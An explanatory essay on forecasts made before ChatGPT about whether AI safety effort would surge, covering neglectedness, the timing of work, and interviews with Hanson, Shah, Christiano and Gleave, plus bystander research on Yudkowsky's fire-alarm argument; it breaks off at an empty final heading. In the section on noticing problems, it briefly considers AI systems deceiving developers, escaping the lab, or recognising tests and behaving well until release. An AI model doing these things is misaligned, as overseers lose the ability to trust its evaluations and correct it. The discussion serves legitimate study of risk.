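# Predictions made before 2022 that powerful AI would bring a surge of safety effort, and how they turned out

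## Why the future of AI safety effort mattered before 2022

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field do technical research, such as studying how to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend or how to find out what a trained model has learned. Others work on policy, governance and advocacy. AI safety effort means paid work of either kind. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and the possibility that a badly handled AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would be human extinction or damage from which humanity never recovers.

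Through the 2010s most people in the field expected AGI to be decades away, so they had to decide how much safety work to do in advance. That depended partly on how much they expected others to do later. Many expected AI companies, universities and governments to take up safety once AI looked powerful (the surge view). But the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in a 2017 essay that no event short of AGI would produce shared agreement that it was time to act (the no-alarm view). The researcher Katja Grace argued that concern would rise step by step without any single alarm (the gradual view). The three views differed on the effect of salience events, meaning advances or accidents that make AI's power or danger plain to people outside the field. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was the largest such event up to then, and people could check all three predictions against it.

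Forecasts of future safety effort had practical uses well before 2022. A graduate student choosing a thesis topic in 2016 could use them to judge how much a thesis on AI safety would matter. It might add very little if thousands of salaried professionals were going to work on the same problem by 2030, but it might be a noticeable fraction of all the work ever done on the problem if nobody else took it up. Donors deciding whether to fund a research group faced the same question.

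### A field of a few hundred people

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research and about 100 on non-technical work. He added up estimates for each organisation, using staff pages, publication lists, LinkedIn and direct enquiries. His ranges were wide, at 99 to 558 for technical work and 41 to 203 for non-technical work. About 55 of the technical researchers worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced models. His largest single entry, 80 people, was a catch-all for independent researchers, students and others outside the listed groups.

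Another count, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, combined three estimates and also arrived at about 400. One of the three was McAleese's own with small adjustments, so the agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it seems. Stricter estimates were lower. In the forum discussion *Is AI safety still neglected*, one respondent guessed from conversations with researchers that fewer than 200 people were thinking about AI safety full-time and fewer than 50 were doing promising work on existential risk.

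AI safety was a very small field in 2015. A commenter who was around then recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. He was disputing a model's estimate of about 50, and the person who built the model conceded the point. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, spending roughly doubled in 2015 to $3.3 million and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. Part of that growth reflects higher salaries rather than more work, because several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Publications grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, according to figures that a commenter under McAleese's post took from a study of the literature. Those totals include posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and the number of posts grew much faster than the number of preprints.

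For comparison, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, put the number of people doing capabilities work (work that makes AI systems more powerful) at over 100,000 in 2022. McAleese thought the figure was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. Even by his stricter definition, almost certainly fewer people worked on safety than on capabilities.

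How small the AI safety field was depends on where one draws the boundary, so the claim that "only 400 people" worked on the problem depends on who is counted. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates what academics in neighbouring areas contributed without calling it AI safety. It puts their contribution at at least the same order of magnitude as that of effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the early field's money and people. The writer was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers. One critic replied that he would still much rather have the small field's output from the previous ten years than that of the neighbouring areas. This is compatible with the estimate, because the critic was judging how useful the work was, not how much of it there was.

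### From neglectedness to a discount

These headcounts mattered because of neglectedness, which means how little work a problem receives relative to its size. 80,000 Hours used it as one of three factors for choosing what to work on, along with scale (how much good a full solution would do) and solvability (how much of the problem a doubling of resources would solve). Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the good that one extra person or dollar does. A larger problem can absorb more people before it stops being neglected. A respondent in *Is AI safety still neglected* calculated that if AI safety were ten times as large a problem as biological risk, and the usual assumption about returns held, it should get ten times the resources.

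The standard measure of neglectedness was how many people or dollars currently go to the problem, wording that *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* quotes from 80,000 Hours. But for someone who joins early, the relevant quantity is all the work the problem will have received by the time people need the solution. Most of that work may still lie in the future, so a field that is tiny today can still receive a lot of work in total.

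This is the argument for discounting early work, which means lowering its estimated value because much more work is expected to follow. The argument depends on four premises.

1. Returns diminish. The more work a problem has received, the less a further unit adds.
2. Later workers substitute for early ones. They can do what the early people would have done.
3. Later workers come unprompted. They would arrive whether or not anybody had started before them.
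4. They come in time, before the danger does.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, modelled diminishing returns precisely. If nobody knows whether a problem will take a hundred person-years or a million, and every order of magnitude in between is equally likely, then going from 100 to 1,000 person-years raises the chance of success by as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, though the second step takes ten times as much work. The expected benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of the total resources. One extra unit of work adds an amount inversely proportional to that total, so doubling the total halves the next person's contribution.

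*Against neglectedness* disputes this premise for problems that resemble a jigsaw, where nearly all the value arrives with the last piece. If the puzzle takes a fixed number of hours, an early hour is worth as much as a late one, however many other people are working on it. This is a good objection when people know roughly how much work the problem needs. When they have no idea, Cotton-Barratt's reasoning still applies, because averaging over the possible amounts of work again gives logarithmic returns. AI safety before 2022 looks much more like the second case.

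The claim that later work can substitute for earlier work is easier to doubt, because people who join a field late do not spread themselves evenly over it. A problem can attract many people while one promising approach to it gets almost none, so *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for counting the people working on each solution separately. A newcomer in 2030 would have better tools than a researcher in 2015, and real systems to study, and might redo the earlier work in a fraction of the time, but that would not help an approach that newcomers ignore.

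People tend to underrate the importance of the requirement that later workers come unprompted. If they come because early people wrote the textbooks, trained the first students and persuaded a few company executives, then part of their work is a product of the early work and should count toward its value rather than against it.

An event that draws attention to AI risk has to come early enough to give people years to retrain, find supervisors and learn which approaches have already failed. The field had very few senior people who could teach newcomers, and a sudden rush of applicants would not fix that in the short run.

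### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much future effort matters. It assumes logarithmic returns and a world with ten years to solve the problem. If 400 people work on it throughout, the total is 4,000 person-years, and one more person-year adds 1/4,000 (leaving out a constant that cancels in every comparison below).

If 400 people instead work for seven years and 10,000 work for the last three, the total is 7 × 400 + 3 × 10,000 = 32,800 person-years, and one more increases it by 1/32,800. The same early year of work is then worth about one-eighth as much, only because the forecast of what other people will do has changed.

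Early work can recover some of this lost value if it counts for more than late work, say because 10,000 later people build on its results. If one early year is worth k late ones, the early years amount to 2,800k, the total is 2,800k + 30,000, and an extra early year adds a share of k / (2,800k + 30,000). That share equals the original 1/4,000 when k = 25. Without the premium, the share is about an eighth of the original, but k has to be more than eight because the premium also raises the value of colleagues' early years, making the early period more crowded as well as more valuable.

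Uncertainty about the surge makes the discount on early work considerably smaller. If the surge has only a 50% chance of happening, the expected value of an early year is half of its full value plus half of about 12% of that value, or 56%. Because the value of a year of work is proportional to 1/R, this calculation averages 1/R over the scenarios. Discounting by the average forecast of 18,400 person-years instead gives 22%, a mistake Cotton-Barratt warned about in general terms. The scenarios in which few people join contribute most of the expected value, because an extra person matters most in them. Somebody could therefore think a surge more likely than not and still be right to discount early work only moderately.

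The table shows the value of one more early year as a share of what it would be if the number of people stayed at 400. The calculation assumes that early work has a premium only if the surge comes.

| One early year is worth | Surge certain | 90% chance of a surge | 50% chance of a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 late year | 12% | 21% | 56% |
| 5 late years | 45% | 51% | 73% |
| 10 late years | 69% | 72% | 84% |
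| 25 late years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The discount on early work shrinks if that work draws in some of the later arrivals, so that part of the surge grows in proportion to it. If about two thirds of the surge grows this way, one extra early year brings in enough later ones to cancel the discount completely, even if early work is no more valuable in itself than later work. If all of it does, an early year is worth more than it would be without any surge. Some discount was due even without a surge, as in any young field that expected to keep growing. McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000. A field that starts with 400 people and grows at that rate for ten years accumulates about 15,400 person-years, which cuts the value of an early year to roughly a quarter of what it would be if the field stayed at 400. Expecting a surge as well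 roughly halved the remaining value.

### Ord on when to do which work

The example treats all work as interchangeable. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, who was also at FHI, instead asked which kinds of work are better done early and which are better done late. He found one effect that favours delay and four that favour working early.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood or the best way to address it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk was more pressing, that policy would have been the better route, or that mainstream AI research was going to do the work anyway. The last possibility is a small version of the discount argument, but Ord lists it among several ways early work can miss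 its target and does not single it out.

Course setting and self-improvement, by contrast, are reasons to act early. Course setting means working out what to aim at and steering towards it. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong problem, the longer it takes to notice, the more effort it wastes. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that take little effort to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains early have longer to use them.

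Labour spent on growth produces more labour later. Invested money might buy twice as much work after two or three decades, and recruitment can do much better. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well yield a hundred extra hours later. He also warned that rapid growth can dilute a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Work has serial depth when each step must wait for the one before, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. If safety research needs a long chain of results that build on each other, then ten thousand people in the last three years cannot do the work of four hundred over ten, even though they put in more person-years. Ord was less sure of this effect than of any other, since he did not know how many years ahead such a chain would have to start, and the business examples he had in mind took a couple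 of years at most. Forethought's more recent *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a robust AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time and so suffers if people put it off.

Ord concluded that people should set a course early and build general-purpose resources such as money, influence and advocates, which keep their value even if the expected dangers change. Direct research on a specific danger should mostly come later, though some should start early because it has to be done in sequence. A survey of 174 experts had given 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them had given 2050, so he expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk arrived. Given that timeline, he found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the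 expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on better direction could produce ten times as much value.

Ord offers these as rough guesses, but they show why the surge forecast weakened the case for some people's early work more than others'. A technical researcher in 2014 could expect their work to matter less because it was hard to foresee what would be useful, and because many others might later join the field. Both problems were smaller for someone building the field, whose aim was to bring those people in. But the forecast weakened the case for field-building too, since early recruiting was valuable only to the extent that later effort depended on it. If companies and governments were going to take up safety work anyway, the recruiting was unnecessary.

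Ord allowed exceptions even for direct research. Some early results might show whether a risk was credible. Others might earn the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, which he thought could enlarge the later effort enormously. A movement that stays abstract for too long also has trouble keeping its members and donors. A reader added that people who try concrete research learn things about the problem that they could not have learned by planning.

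### Preparing for the early case

Not long afterwards Ord added a postscript with a reason for early research that Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. It applies when nobody knows when the danger will come, returns diminish, and the yearly amount of work rises over time. Under those conditions, the sooner the danger comes, the less work anyone will have done on it, and the more each unit of work counts. In the worked example, if AGI arrives at the end of year seven, before the surge, the total is only 2,800 person-years. One more person-year then adds 1/2,800, nearly twelve times what it adds if the surge comes in time.

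The forecast of a surge in safety effort lowered the value of early work on distant dangers, because many more people would be working on them later, but it did not lower the value of work on dangers that might arrive before the surge. Someone who firmly expected the surge therefore still had a reason to work early on the scenarios in which it would come too late.

Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on this. He split the future into AI that comes soon (S, within two decades of 2015) and AI that comes later (L, in the five decades or so after that), and compared the value v of a little extra work on each:

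v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n measures how well present work fits it, allowing for nearsightedness, and r is the total work it will have received by the time it arrives. He collected guesses from his colleagues at FHI. The median guesses were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work fitted it 1.5 times as well, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. The product is about 3.3, so on these guesses extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much, although hardly anyone thought the early case was more likely.

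That model takes other people's future work as fixed. Cotton-Barratt built a second one on the opposite assumption, that attention attracts more attention, so 1% more work to date means 1% more at every later point. The result then depends only on how much work each scenario has received so far. His colleagues' median estimate was that the distant scenario had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on it about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the near one. He designed the two models to err in different directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. The answer therefore depended on whether later effort would arrive by itself or grow out of the early effort, and in 2015 nobody had evidence on that.

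His colleagues did not agree about the size of the later effort either. Without discussing the question first, they gave five guesses at the ratio of later to sooner work: 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. Cotton-Barratt said that replacing one person's estimates with another's might be enough to turn a clear preference for the near scenario into a clear preference for the distant one. He added that the result also depended a good deal on the logarithmic assumption.

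Donors faced the same problem with money. Spending early would improve the odds of a good outcome if AGI came soon, but investing would let them fund more research later. In the simple model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best policy is to spend nothing on research while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then about 3% of capital a year once the median expected date is a few decades off. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more elaborate tool and tentatively concluded that funders collectively should be spending at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. Cook and Corlouer estimated the actual rate at 3% at most. Their paper is dated 24 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release.

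## The view that effort would come once AI looked powerful

People who put a low value on early safety work gave three reasons to wait. Some believed that nobody could do anything useful yet. Some wanted to save money and talent until the problem was clearer. Others expected AI researchers to solve the safety problems without prompting once the problems became real.

Strictly speaking, only the forecast that institutions will respond by default is the surge view. Someone who thinks useful work is impossible today may have no opinion about who will do it later, and someone who recommends saving resources for later expects the savers to do it. But all three views depend on the danger becoming visible while there is still enough time for the work.

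### Nothing useful to do yet

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison makes the problem look distant and preparation look pointless, since nobody can plan housing for a Martian city before the first settlers land. He did not say in that remark when worrying would become sensible.

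Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, agreed with Ng that the danger was too far off to worry about. But in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, *How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization*, he named signs that it was getting closer. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to detect gas. One was a machine that could formulate its own learning problems, which people still had to do for it. The others were fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. He did not count the full Turing test, because he thought a machine would pass it too late for it to serve as a warning.

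Etzioni expected that once one of his warning signs appeared, there would be ample time to design off switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. He thought preparing any sooner was a form of Pascal's wager, a bet on a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. He also thought it distracted people from existing problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring.

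This is a much better argument than Ng's, because anybody can check whether a canary has collapsed. Its weak point is that it needs a long gap between the collapse and AGI. Etzioni thought AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old, but he was estimating the distance from 2020, not from the collapse, and other experts expected a shorter gap. Self-driving cars and AI doctors are also finished products, so these canaries could collapse late. A company could have the underlying ability for years and be unable to sell it because the system was not safe enough. But anyone who did put an AI doctor into practice would already have solved a limited safety problem, though perhaps not in a way that would work for AGI.

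### Saving for later

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University made the fullest case for saving resources for later. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, interviewed him on 5 September 2019. He was one of four people it asked that summer whether significant effort to reduce AI risk was worthwhile. AI Impacts chose all four because they were more optimistic than most of the field. Their answers therefore show how optimists reasoned, but are weak evidence of how common optimism was.

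In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepted that AI would eventually deserve a great deal of attention, but said that people should "build up a field just before you want to use a field". He gave two ordinary reasons for delay: people will know more later, and resources they save now will give them more to work with. He also argued that people in the year 1000 would not have known where to begin if asked to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, and that founding an academic field for the purpose would have been absurd.

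He also doubted that anyone could study failures in the abstract. Engineers checking a nuclear plant can consider what would follow from each possible failure, and each pair of failures, because they have a design in front of them. He thought most safety effort would and should go to faults that people could see in real systems.

Hanson accepted that one scenario would justify early work. If AI went from harmless to unstoppable suddenly and in one place, people could influence it only beforehand, and since nobody would know the date, they would have to start immediately. If the average expected arrival time were two centuries away and the jump were equally likely in any year, the chance of it happening next year would be half a percent, which is high enough to act on. But if progress came in many small steps, the arrival date might vary by only about 10% around the average, and the chance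 for next year would be close to zero. Hanson believed progress came in small steps, arguing that most innovations are small and that the AI boom of the 2010s looked like earlier booms. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and that the early arrival that gave Cotton-Barratt a reason to start work immediately was very unlikely.

Hanson's advice depended on his forecast of AI progress. An interviewer described research on how to make systems like those of 2019 safe, based on the assumption that AGI would resemble them and might come within 20 years. Hanson replied that he had no objection to the research if that assumption was right, but he thought it improbable.

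Even so, he never recommended dropping the subject, because someone always has to be close enough to a problem to ask whether its time has come. He thought 100 people would be enough, or perhaps 10. He also proposed a tracking system that would tell people when to start building the field. He had been studying 20 years of ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of American job were, and a break in the trend would be one possible signal. He admitted that such data measure AI's ordinary economic effects and would not pick up the extreme possibilities. As with Etzioni's canaries, the signal may therefore come after the dangerous systems exist.

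Hanson also argued that early work could do harm. Enthusiasts had been saying for 50 years that it was time to colonise space, and the public had learned to ignore them. He feared the same would happen with AI risk, which had perhaps 100 experts and 100,000 fans, because the fans drop the experts' caveats and predict doom. When no doom follows, people stop listening and may act too late when the danger is real. If he was right, early advocacy would shrink the later surge of effort, whereas Ord hoped that early movement-building would multiply later work.

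However, Hanson's own counterexample, computer security, weakens the point because it shows that credible experts can fail to get people to act. The field has careful experts and no crowd of fans. Hanson thought its experts were roughly right, but he said most firms ignored them because they had more immediate business concerns.

Hanson was still writing about the question shortly before ChatGPT's release. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists a Hanson post from 30 June 2022 titled "Why Not Wait?".

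### Others will do it by default

The other three people whom AI Impacts interviewed were safety researchers. One of them, Rohin Shah, was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, held on 6 August 2019, he gave the most explicit forecast that others would solve the problem. He put the chance at roughly 90% that AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against people, even if longtermists did nothing more about it. Longtermists give great weight to humanity's distant future, and they did much of the early work on AI risk. Shah first said "80 to 90%" and remarked that 90% felt far too confident for something nobody can predict. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually large.

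Shah explained that his estimate was for a world in which the AI safety field had vanished but its past work remained, along with conscientious AI researchers who had never been part of it. He was not estimating how things would go if nobody had done any early work. He also left out other dangers, such as people gradually handing control of the economy to AI systems without any system deceiving them, which he thought was still quite possible.

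Shah's main reason was that he expected a gradual takeoff, with a system twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four, and time at each step to notice what was going wrong. He pointed out that the usual name, "slow takeoff", is misleading because the process might not take long. Under gradual takeoff, systems should fail in small ways before any can fail in a way that kills everyone. Shah thought a catastrophe would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system trying to do so.

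Shah also relied on developers' interest in their own survival. When an interviewer suggested that competition would push companies to build more powerful AI despite safety failures, he answered that extinction would kill the winner too. He argued that racing a little faster was a bad trade for any developer, because it brought slightly more power and a slightly higher chance that everyone would die. Writing about the interviews five months later in the Alignment Newsletter, his regular digest of safety research, he added that he would worry more if the danger was real and people still disagreed about it when powerful AI arrived, or if a small lead could bring a decisive advantage over everyone else.

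The rest of his case depended less on other people's actions. He expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would use concepts that people also use. He also doubted that a system would have a fixed goal separate from its general intelligence, as many classic arguments for AI risk assume. In the newsletter he said that most of his optimism came from the general points that researchers would not ignore warning signs and that the arguments for catastrophe were not watertight.

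Shah was much more pessimistic about a fast takeoff. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more, though he trusted that number less than any of his others. He very tentatively gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Hanson could recommend waiting because he thought there was a century or more left, but on Shah's timeline the later effort would have to arrive and succeed fairly quickly.

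AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from 13 August 2019, gives a more cautious version of the optimistic view. Christiano, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that alignment failure, meaning failure to build AI systems that try to do what people want, made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He said he had made the number up. He was optimistic because he saw several chances to avoid disaster, which he called saving throws. There might be no real problem, or people might cope with it just by trying, or they might solve it on paper beforehand. If all of that failed, they might see that the systems were dangerous and decline to build them. He noted that these chances are not independent, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also less likely to coordinate.

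Christiano expected others to become more concerned, because people do not want to build AI that works against them and can do more to avoid it as the evidence gets clearer. He still thought work at the time was valuable. Because almost nobody was working on the problem, he thought a thousand people working full-time for 20 years might cut the 10% loss to 5%. One person might contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or 1 part in 20,000 of the value of the whole future, which he called a good deal.

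Adam Gleave, another PhD student at the Berkeley centre, was less impressed by the research community. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from 27 August 2019, he said that it paid too little attention to safe and reliable systems and had become almost obsessed with flashy results. He said that aeronautical engineers have very high safety standards and their early aircraft still crash. AI researchers lacked that safety culture, in his view, and he did not expect them to develop it until they faced strong outside or commercial pressure. He thought makers of autonomous vehicles had a reasonably good safety record, but said the risks in that business were obvious to everyone.

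Yet Gleave also expected the largest surge of the four. He thought most researchers found the subject premature, and that nearer the time there would be "naturally 100s of times more people working on the problem". A surge that large would greatly reduce the value of early work. In the previous section's worked example, if 40,000 people instead of 10,000 joined for the last three years, an early year of work would keep only about 3% of its value. Gleave wanted to lay foundations that the later people could use and push mainstream researchers to pay attention sooner, rather than have a small separate community try to solve everything by itself.

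| | Forecast of others' later effort | Estimate of the danger | View of present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Researchers will notice failures and correct them | About 10% chance of extinction through AI optimizing against people, without further longtermist effort | Did safety research himself, while agreeing with most of Hanson's case |
| Christiano | More people will act as the evidence gets clearer | Future about 10% worse in expectation | Very valuable, because so few people do it |
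| Gleave | Hundreds of times more people, but under pressure and later than he would like | 60–70% chance that advanced AI poses a significant risk of harm without extra effort | Worth a lot of effort, mainly on foundations |
| Hanson | Most effort will come when people face concrete failures | Gave no number | Keep 10 to 100 people on it and save the rest |

The estimates of danger measure different things. Gleave's "significant risk of harm" is much broader than extinction, and he was fairly optimistic that things would work out even without a safety community. He thought there was a 20–30% chance that AI researchers would solve the problem almost regardless of what the safety community did, and a 10% chance that the problem was so hard that probably nothing would help. Early work could make a difference in the remaining 60–70%.

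### Noticing a problem and fixing its cause

Shah's forecast depends on researchers learning from small failures. He told AI Impacts that they would presumably do so and "not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". He was fairly confident that several people would disagree with that claim, and he did not know why their intuitions differed from his.

Shah cited research on fairness as evidence. After somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups worse than others, a great deal of research on the problem soon followed. Companies kept using unfair systems in the meantime, but Shah thought this was the right decision for society because the benefits outweighed the harm.

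A commenter on the newsletter objected that machine-learning researchers often try random fixes until something seems to work, and gave image generation as an example. Until about 2014, researchers judged image-generating programs mainly by likelihood, a measure of how well a program has captured the whole range of real images. Then came generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Their pictures were so convincing that researchers replaced likelihood with measures of picture quality. By the commenter's account, it took a while before people realised that the new programs scored terribly on likelihood and left out entire classes of images. Most later repairs looked to the commenter like hacks, and a huge gap in likelihood remained. The commenter feared that safety problems would likewise get little attention at first and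 then, when they turned up again, just enough patching to let capabilities work continue.

Shah replied that researchers behave this way when the results do not immediately matter. For example, people who want attractive pictures may not care whether a program can draw everything. He asked whether anybody would ignore extremely compelling evidence that any AI system above a certain size would kill everyone. He thought it depended on how bad the problem would be and how strong the evidence was. In his view, existing problems were real but not that bad, while the long-term dangers would be terrible but were not yet obviously real. He thought that if they were real, evidence would accumulate and people would take them seriously.

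The reply is reasonable, since nobody suffered much from image generators with a narrow range, but it weakens the original claim. Shah first predicted that researchers will fix the problems they notice, then that they will do so when the stakes are high and the evidence is compelling. The main question is then whether the evidence will become compelling in time, and the fairness example does not help to answer it.

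Many people took up fairness research once they saw the problem, which is good evidence that effort follows attention but poor evidence that developers will fix causes before they go on. Shah himself said that nobody thought the problem was solved and that companies deployed biased systems because the benefits were larger than the costs. Similarly, a company that sees a worrying failure in a profitable system will often have to weigh revenue it can count on against a catastrophe that may be unlikely, and at each step it may reasonably conclude that the system is worth releasing.

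Unfair decisions also leave traces that outsiders can find and measure. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, described a failure that might not leave such traces, in which developers misread what went wrong and launch a bigger version that deceives them. Shah thought it would be strange if an AI hid information and nobody investigated, but said he had no particular argument why it could not happen.

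Another commenter pointed out that people normally test a design by running it. This works until a system is clever enough to escape from the laboratory, or to recognise a test and behave well until its release. The commenter also thought that one careless group would be enough to cause a disaster, and that a ban would be hard to enforce when the main requirement was access to a computer. A third commenter replied that this assumed a sudden jump in ability, and Shah said that he would agree more with the worries if such a jump happened. Gradual progress would weaken the worry about a single careless group, because no group would be far ahead of the rest. It would do less to weaken the worry about tests, since a system could learn to recognise them gradually.

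Shah and Christiano both thought they could learn more about how institutions behave. Shah said that historical studies of how people had handled new technologies, or studies of how AI researchers dealt with problems, might change his mind. Christiano wanted to see how well the relevant institutions solved similar problems. Developers' behaviour after ChatGPT's release is evidence of this kind.

In 2019, most AI researchers were not worried. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought the case for danger was already strong, so they took this indifference as a sign that better arguments would not help later either. The second commenter agreed, and compared offering better arguments to showing a creationist one more transitional fossil. Christiano thought the evidence was still weak, which would explain why it had persuaded so few people.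 As Bergal (2019) summarised his position, people's lack of worry now did not mean that they would be calm when human-level AI was closer. Shah gave the second commenter much the same answer.

Christiano also said he would come close to MIRI's pessimism only if he believed that the problem was insolubly hard and that nobody would ever be able to show this more convincingly than MIRI already could. His optimism about later effort therefore depended on the evidence becoming clearer before it was too late, and Yudkowsky had argued two years earlier that this would not happen.

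## The view that no clear signal would ever come

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay argued against waiting. He wrote that if nobody can do useful work on AGI yet, the alternative is to wait for an event that makes it clear to everyone that AGI is close and that it is now all right to start. Nobody had said what that event would be, and he predicted that it would never come. His reasons included how people behave in groups and how badly they forecast technology.

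### The smoke experiment

The part about groups starts from a social psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. In five of eight groups made up of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

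If students in groups of three had each behaved as the lone students did, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in three of the eight groups (38%).

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. People don't want to look panicky about something that may be harmless, so each tries to look calm while watching the others, and takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well.

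Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire, since he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence, yet people sit and look at the smoke but get up for the alarm. He concluded that the alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the possible fire, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. People can then leave without losing face.

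He thought people who hesitate believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried about looking foolish. To check for this with AGI, he suggested imagining that you believe AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and then imagining that everyone else on Earth also believes it and agrees on what to do. If acting feels much easier in the second case, the hesitation comes from fear of looking foolish rather than doubt about the date.

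### Later research on bystanders

Psychologists have repeated this kind of experiment many times with the same basic result. *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Barleben and O’Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that bystanders reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The effect in the smoke experiment was therefore stronger than usual.

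Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect shrank when people saw the situation as dangerous, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. They suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with a companion. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

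Other researchers have asked whether anyone in a group helps, rather than whether each person is less likely to. Stalder re-examined the 1981 review and found that when bystanders could communicate only in limited ways, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. When they could communicate fully, group size made no difference. *Bystander Apathy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states that larger groups are less likely to act even collectively. This happened in the smoke room, but it does not hold in general.

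*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined surveillance footage of 219 real conflicts in the streets of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would by a factor of 1.1. The study counted mild acts such as a calming gesture, and a street fight is much easier to recognise than smoke of unknown origin. The result still matters for AI safety because the amount of work the field gets depends on how many people act in total, and a large audience in which most people do nothing can still supply more workers than a small one.

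According to these findings, people hold each other back much less when the danger is obvious than when it is unclear. Yudkowsky's analogy to the experiment therefore depends on the danger from AI staying ambiguous until very late. Christiano and Shah expected the evidence to become clearer as AI improved, so they would expect the effect to fade.

Research on evacuations raises a further problem, because embarrassment may not be what holds people back. According to *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of the field, other people's passivity may lower a person's estimate of the danger, or it may lead people to set aside their own judgement. If the first mechanism dominates, strong enough evidence can get people moving without any alarm, so Yudkowsky's argument needs something closer to the second. The review also cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained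 people on information from others, which would make specialists less likely than the public to be reassured by others' inaction.

Alarms do not always work either. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, researchers stopped a bus in a tunnel and surrounded it with artificial smoke. The passengers talked about the smoke but did nothing. When a siren sounded, they became alarmed but stayed in their seats. The first nine left after a recorded voice told them there was a fire and they should go to the nearest exit. The passengers knew they were taking part in an evacuation experiment, which may have made them wait for instructions. Still, the siren was a public signal, and it was not enough to make them leave without instructions.

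### Why AGI would have no alarm

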